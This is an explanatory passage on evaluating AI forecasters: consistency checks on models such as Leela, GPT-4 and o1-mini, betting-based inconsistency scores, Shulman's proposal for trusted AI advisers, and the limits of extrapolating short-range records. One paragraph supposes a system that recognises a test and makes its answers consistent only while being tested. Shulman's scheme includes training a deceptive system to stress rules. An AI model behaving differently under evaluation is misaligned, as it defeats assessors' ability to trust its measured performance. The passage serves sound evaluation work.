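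Chess allows many checks of this kind. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't affect who should win. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any human and rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). They created 200,000 such positions and compared Leela's rating of each with its rating of a rotated or mirrored version. The two ratings differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of cases, or about 180 positions. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after Black played the move Leela had recommended, a blunder that gave White a chance of checkmate.

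These failures were rare, but an algorithm that searched for them found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. So a low failure rate on random checks doesn't mean failures will be rare when somebody searches for them.

Fluri and colleagues also ran four checks on forecasts by two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called scores above 0.2 strong violations.

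| Check | What the answers must satisfy | GPT-3.5: strong violations | GPT-4: strong violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 53% | 11% |
| Paraphrase | Different wordings get the same probability | 31% | 13% |
| Monotonicity | Later years never get a slower world record | 42% | 16% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 69% | 59% |

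The last row looks worse than it is because Bayes' rule is scored differently. For the negation check, a violation is strong if the two probabilities add up to more than 120% or less than 80%. For Bayes' rule, the score is the square root of the difference between the two sides of the equation, so a difference of just over 4 percentage points counts as strong.

The checks also work for legal decisions, where people may never agree on the right answer. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then changed their criminal records. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail at first but granted it when the suspect had a worse record. We can see that the two answers conflict without knowing the right decision.

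### Inconsistency as a betting loss

Betting losses give a common measure for different kinds of inconsistency. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to an event and 50% to its negation, which adds up to 110%. At those probabilities, a bet that pays $1 if the event happens costs 60 cents, and a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't costs 50 cents. Someone who buys both spends $1.10 and gets back $1, so they lose 10 cents whatever happens. If the probabilities added up to 90%, someone who sold both bets would lose 10 cents.

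Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turn this idea into a score. They calculate the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster in a market with a particular pricing rule. If the forecaster gives p to an event and q to its negation, the score is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

For 60% and 50%, V is about 0.01, the threshold for failing the check. A forecaster that gives 89% and 1% is also 10 points away from a total of 100%, but its V is about 0.06 because small differences matter more near 0% and 100%. An event with a probability of 11% should happen eleven times as often as one with a probability of 1%.

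The same method covers ten kinds of check, including several on conditional probabilities. On questions from forecasting platforms, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of the negation checks and 27% of the checks in which one event implies another (for example, winning the World Cup implies surviving the group stage).

### How well consistency predicts accuracy

Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistent forecasters are also accurate by comparing language models' inconsistency scores with their Brier scores on questions that had since resolved. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that the two scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship. The last row uses a general exam for language models instead of a consistency check.

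| Measure | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Probability that two events both happen | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on the general exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional check did very well, but it was the best of ten on the first set of questions, so luck may have helped it. The combined score did only slightly better than the exam, which has nothing to do with forecasting. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and better at forecasting. They also compared few forecasters. One comparison had 14, and several of those were the same model with different instructions. With 14 forecasters, a correlation of 0.62 has a 95% interval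 from about 0.13 to 0.87. A second measure of inconsistency gave higher combined correlations, 0.85 and 0.66.

These correlations compare different forecasters, but an assessor usually wants to know whether a single forecaster is less accurate in the subclasses where it is less consistent. She can test this on subclasses with known outcomes before she relies on consistency in a subclass without them.

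A consistent forecaster can still be wrong. One that assigns 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks but fails the conditional check, because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%. A more elaborate forecaster can pass every check and still be useless. For example, if it answers all questions about the weather in Cairo from accurate records for Oslo, its probabilities will be consistent because they describe a real climate, but they will be wrong for Cairo.

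Making a forecaster more consistent may not make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a program that asked GPT-4o mini related questions and adjusted its answers to make them more consistent. The adjusted forecasts did better on the consistency checks that the program used, but not reliably on other checks or in accuracy. The guaranteed benefit is small. If the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1 + d, subtracting d/2 from each lowers their average squared error (the Brier score) by d²/4, whether or not the event happens. Changing 60% and 50% to 55% and 45% therefore improves the score by only 0.0025.

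Fluri and colleagues found a similar problem when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong violations of the negation check fell from 11% to 3%, but strong violations of the paraphrase check rose from 13% to 17%. An assessor should therefore keep some checks secret from the developer. She should also ask the system related questions in separate sessions, since a system that recognises the test could make its answers agree only while it is being tested.

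Consistency checks are much better for rejecting a system than for certifying one. They can at least be used straight away on long-range forecasts, and Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks based on questions that resolve by 2028. Forecasts for different periods also provide checks of their own. The chance that a country acquires nuclear weapons within 25 years can't be lower than the chance that it does so within five. If the risk is the same in every period and the periods are independent, a 20% chance in five years implies

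1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ ≈ 67%

in 25 years. A forecaster that says 30% isn't necessarily inconsistent, because it may expect the risk to fall, but the assessor can ask it why.

### Shulman's proposal for AI advisers

The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed a way to extend trust from questions that people can check to questions they can't. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that AI advisers could greatly improve government. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, they could have pointed out which procedures were delaying vaccines. But leaders would need a reason to believe the advice, especially when the company that built the adviser has an interest in the subject. His proposal can be set out in five steps.

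1. Collect rules for good reasoning, such as stating a hypothesis before looking at the data, or asking whether the argument would still seem convincing if it favoured the other political side.
2. Measure how much each rule improves an AI system's answers to questions with known answers.
3. Choose a small, simple set of rules, so that nobody can smuggle the desired answers into them.
4. Train a system to deceive people while obeying the rules, and strengthen the rules until it fails.
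5. Test systems that follow the rules on hard questions from history, using only information from before the answer was known, then apply them to questions that are still open.

One example of the fifth step is asking whether a system with only the knowledge of 1900 could have predicted quantum mechanics. Besides checking a system's record, Shulman wants rival parties to train their own systems and compare the answers, and to use interpretability to find out what a system treats as true.

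The proposal gives the assessor a much larger record, because it certifies a method of reasoning over many kinds of question. This breadth is also a weakness, because the method's success rate is an average over the questions that people could check, and the open questions may be harder in ways that the rules don't cover. Shulman claims only that extending tested rules to difficult topics would probably be much better than how people reason about them now. This could be a good reason to consult such a system, but it isn't enough to decide whether to be 60% or 90% confident in the system's answer.

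He also points out that the world has only one history. A developer can test predictions about the lives of a million workers, which are largely independent of one another, but forecasts about the world economy in one decade mostly depend on the same few events. If 1,000 such forecasts have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, they count as about five independent ones under the earlier formula for effective sample size. A system trained on its mistakes about the 2008 recession has also learned something about unemployment in 2009, so its forecasts of that unemployment are no longer a fair test.

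### The assumption behind extrapolation

The simplest use of this idea is to extend a record from short-range forecasts to long-range ones of the same kind. Let r(h) be the success rate on forecasts made a time h before the outcome. Suppose the assessor knows r(h) for periods up to a year and wants to know it for ten years. She has to assume that the pattern in r(h) continues beyond the tested periods. This is reasonable if the same causes of error operate throughout and build up steadily, but it fails if some causes, such as a revolution or a new technology, take years to have much effect.

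Two hypothetical patterns show how much depends on this assumption. In the first, the forecaster starts 40 percentage points above a coin toss, and its lead halves every two years. In the second, it has a permanent lead of 20 points, plus a temporary lead that starts at about 21 points and shrinks by a fifth every three months.

| Time until the outcome | Shrinking lead | Partly permanent lead |
|---|---|---|
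| 3 months | 87% | 87% |
| 6 months | 84% | 83% |
| 1 year | 78% | 79% |
| 2 years | 70% | 74% |
| 10 years | 51% | 70% |

An assessor with a year of results could hardly tell these patterns apart, even though over ten years one forecaster is almost useless and the other is fairly good. Two-year forecasts would help, but she would need about 1,300 independent ones for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and she would still have to assume that the permanent lead lasts for the other eight years.

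### How well people forecast decades ahead

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has one of the few records long enough to compare with such patterns. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change, up to 25 years ahead. In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock and colleagues (2024) reported the forecasts' AUCs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

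| Topic | Forecasters | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons | Generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes | Both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Accuracy fell at very different rates on the two topics, so an assessor shouldn't assume that a rate measured on one topic applies to another. The follow-up discusses a suggestion by Daniel Treisman, who commented on the original study, that acquiring nuclear weapons depends on a fairly short list of conditions, while each border dispute has its own causes. Accuracy also doesn't have to fall with time. Treisman gives the example of economic development's effect on democracy, which he says is easier to predict in the long run than in the short run.

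This evidence is encouraging but limited. Tetlock and colleagues chose topics on which change is slow, and they warn of small samples, a flawed probability scale and forecasters who had little time to think. The follow-up lists 25-year forecasts for 23 places, of which only India, Pakistan and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons. Specialists on average gave these three probabilities of 71% to 75%, but they also gave Iran 52%. The results could have been considerably different if governments had made a few decisions differently.

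The specialists' Brier score is also hard to interpret by itself. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* cites a score of 0.07 for 25-year forecasts and says it "isn't terrible". The study used topics on which 5% to 25% of cases change over a long period. Forecasting the observed share for every case would score about 0.05 if 5% of cases changed and 0.19 if 25% did, so 0.07 could be poor or very good.

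Older predictions don't add much. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found that most were too vague to score, gave no probabilities or had no simple baseline method to compare them with. For example, a 1964 forecast said that a central data store with "wide access" would arrive between 1971 and 1991, but whether that was correct depends on if "wide access" means thousands of people or millions.

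### Why a short-range record may mislead

Sempere gives several reasons why skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to long-range questions. One is that feedback is slow. A forecaster can learn from hundreds of three-month questions in a year but has to wait ten years to learn from one ten-year question. Another is that forecasters can learn bad habits from short-range questions. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice for the next three months but may be bad advice for the next 20 years.

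A forecaster that always predicts no change may have the best record for a long time. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. There is an 82% chance that none will happen in ten years, and if none does, a forecaster that predicts 0% every year will have a better Brier score than one that correctly predicts 2%. An assessor who used these scores to choose a forecaster for the next 50 years would choose the wrong one, and the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is 64%.

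Long-range questions also tend to cover different subjects from short-range ones, so if a system does worse on two-year questions than on three-month ones, the cause may be the subject rather than the time. Muehlhauser worked for a foundation that wanted long-range forecasts about its grants. He noted that many of its questions lacked clear data on how often similar events had happened, and that some were about events with no precedent. Tetlock had chosen questions for which forecasters could start from such data. Most forecasts in Tetlock's later and better-known project looked only one to six months ahead, and the recent tests of AI systems described earlier also cover a few months at most.

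An assessor can test part of the assumption in four steps.

1. Ask the system the same questions two years, one year and six months before they resolve, so that the subject stays the same.
2. Predict the two-year success rate from the shorter periods alone, then compare it with the actual rate.
3. At each distance, compare the system with a rule that always predicts no change, and extend only its lead over that rule.
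4. Do this separately for each topic.

If the prediction in step 2 fails, she has good reason not to extend the record. If it succeeds, she has support for extending it somewhat beyond two years, but very little for extending it to 25 years.

### Proxies for the outcome

While she waits for real outcomes, the assessor can score a system against something available sooner, such as a forecast that people will make in a year. She can ask the system today what a group of forecasters will say then about an event ten years away. But this measures how well the system predicts opinion. If the group's forecast is wrong, a system that predicted it exactly will still get a perfect score. *AI Forecasting Evaluation*, a guide by a hobbyist who builds forecasting bots, points out a similar problem with scoring bots against the current crowd forecast. This rewards bots that copy the crowd and gives no credit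 to a bot that forecasts better than the crowd.

An early result is sometimes a better proxy. In the guide's example, a model predicts on 1 September that there will be 15,000 flu cases by the end of the year. If 10,000 have occurred by 1 October, the prediction is almost certainly too low. This works for running totals, but early results are hard to find for questions such as whether two countries will go to war.

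A developer can test long-range predictions without waiting decades by training a model only on text from before a certain date and having it predict what happened next. Apart from the risk that later text leaks into the training data, the main problem is that the resulting success rates are for a different model from the one people want to use. That model was trained on text that covers the events, and a new model trained only on old text is usually much smaller than the leading ones because training is so expensive.

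The last option is to treat the judgement of an expert panel as the truth, but the result may then depend on who is on the panel. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters estimated threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. The two groups discussed the questions for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much. A system that agreed with one group would therefore be judged wrong if the other group were the panel.

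A panel also can't recognise a system that is better than itself. Suppose a system is right about 95% of yes/no questions and the panel about 80%, and their errors are independent. Their answers will match on 77% of the questions, so the system will appear to be right 77% of the time. A system that always gave the panel's answer, mistakes included, would appear to be right every time.
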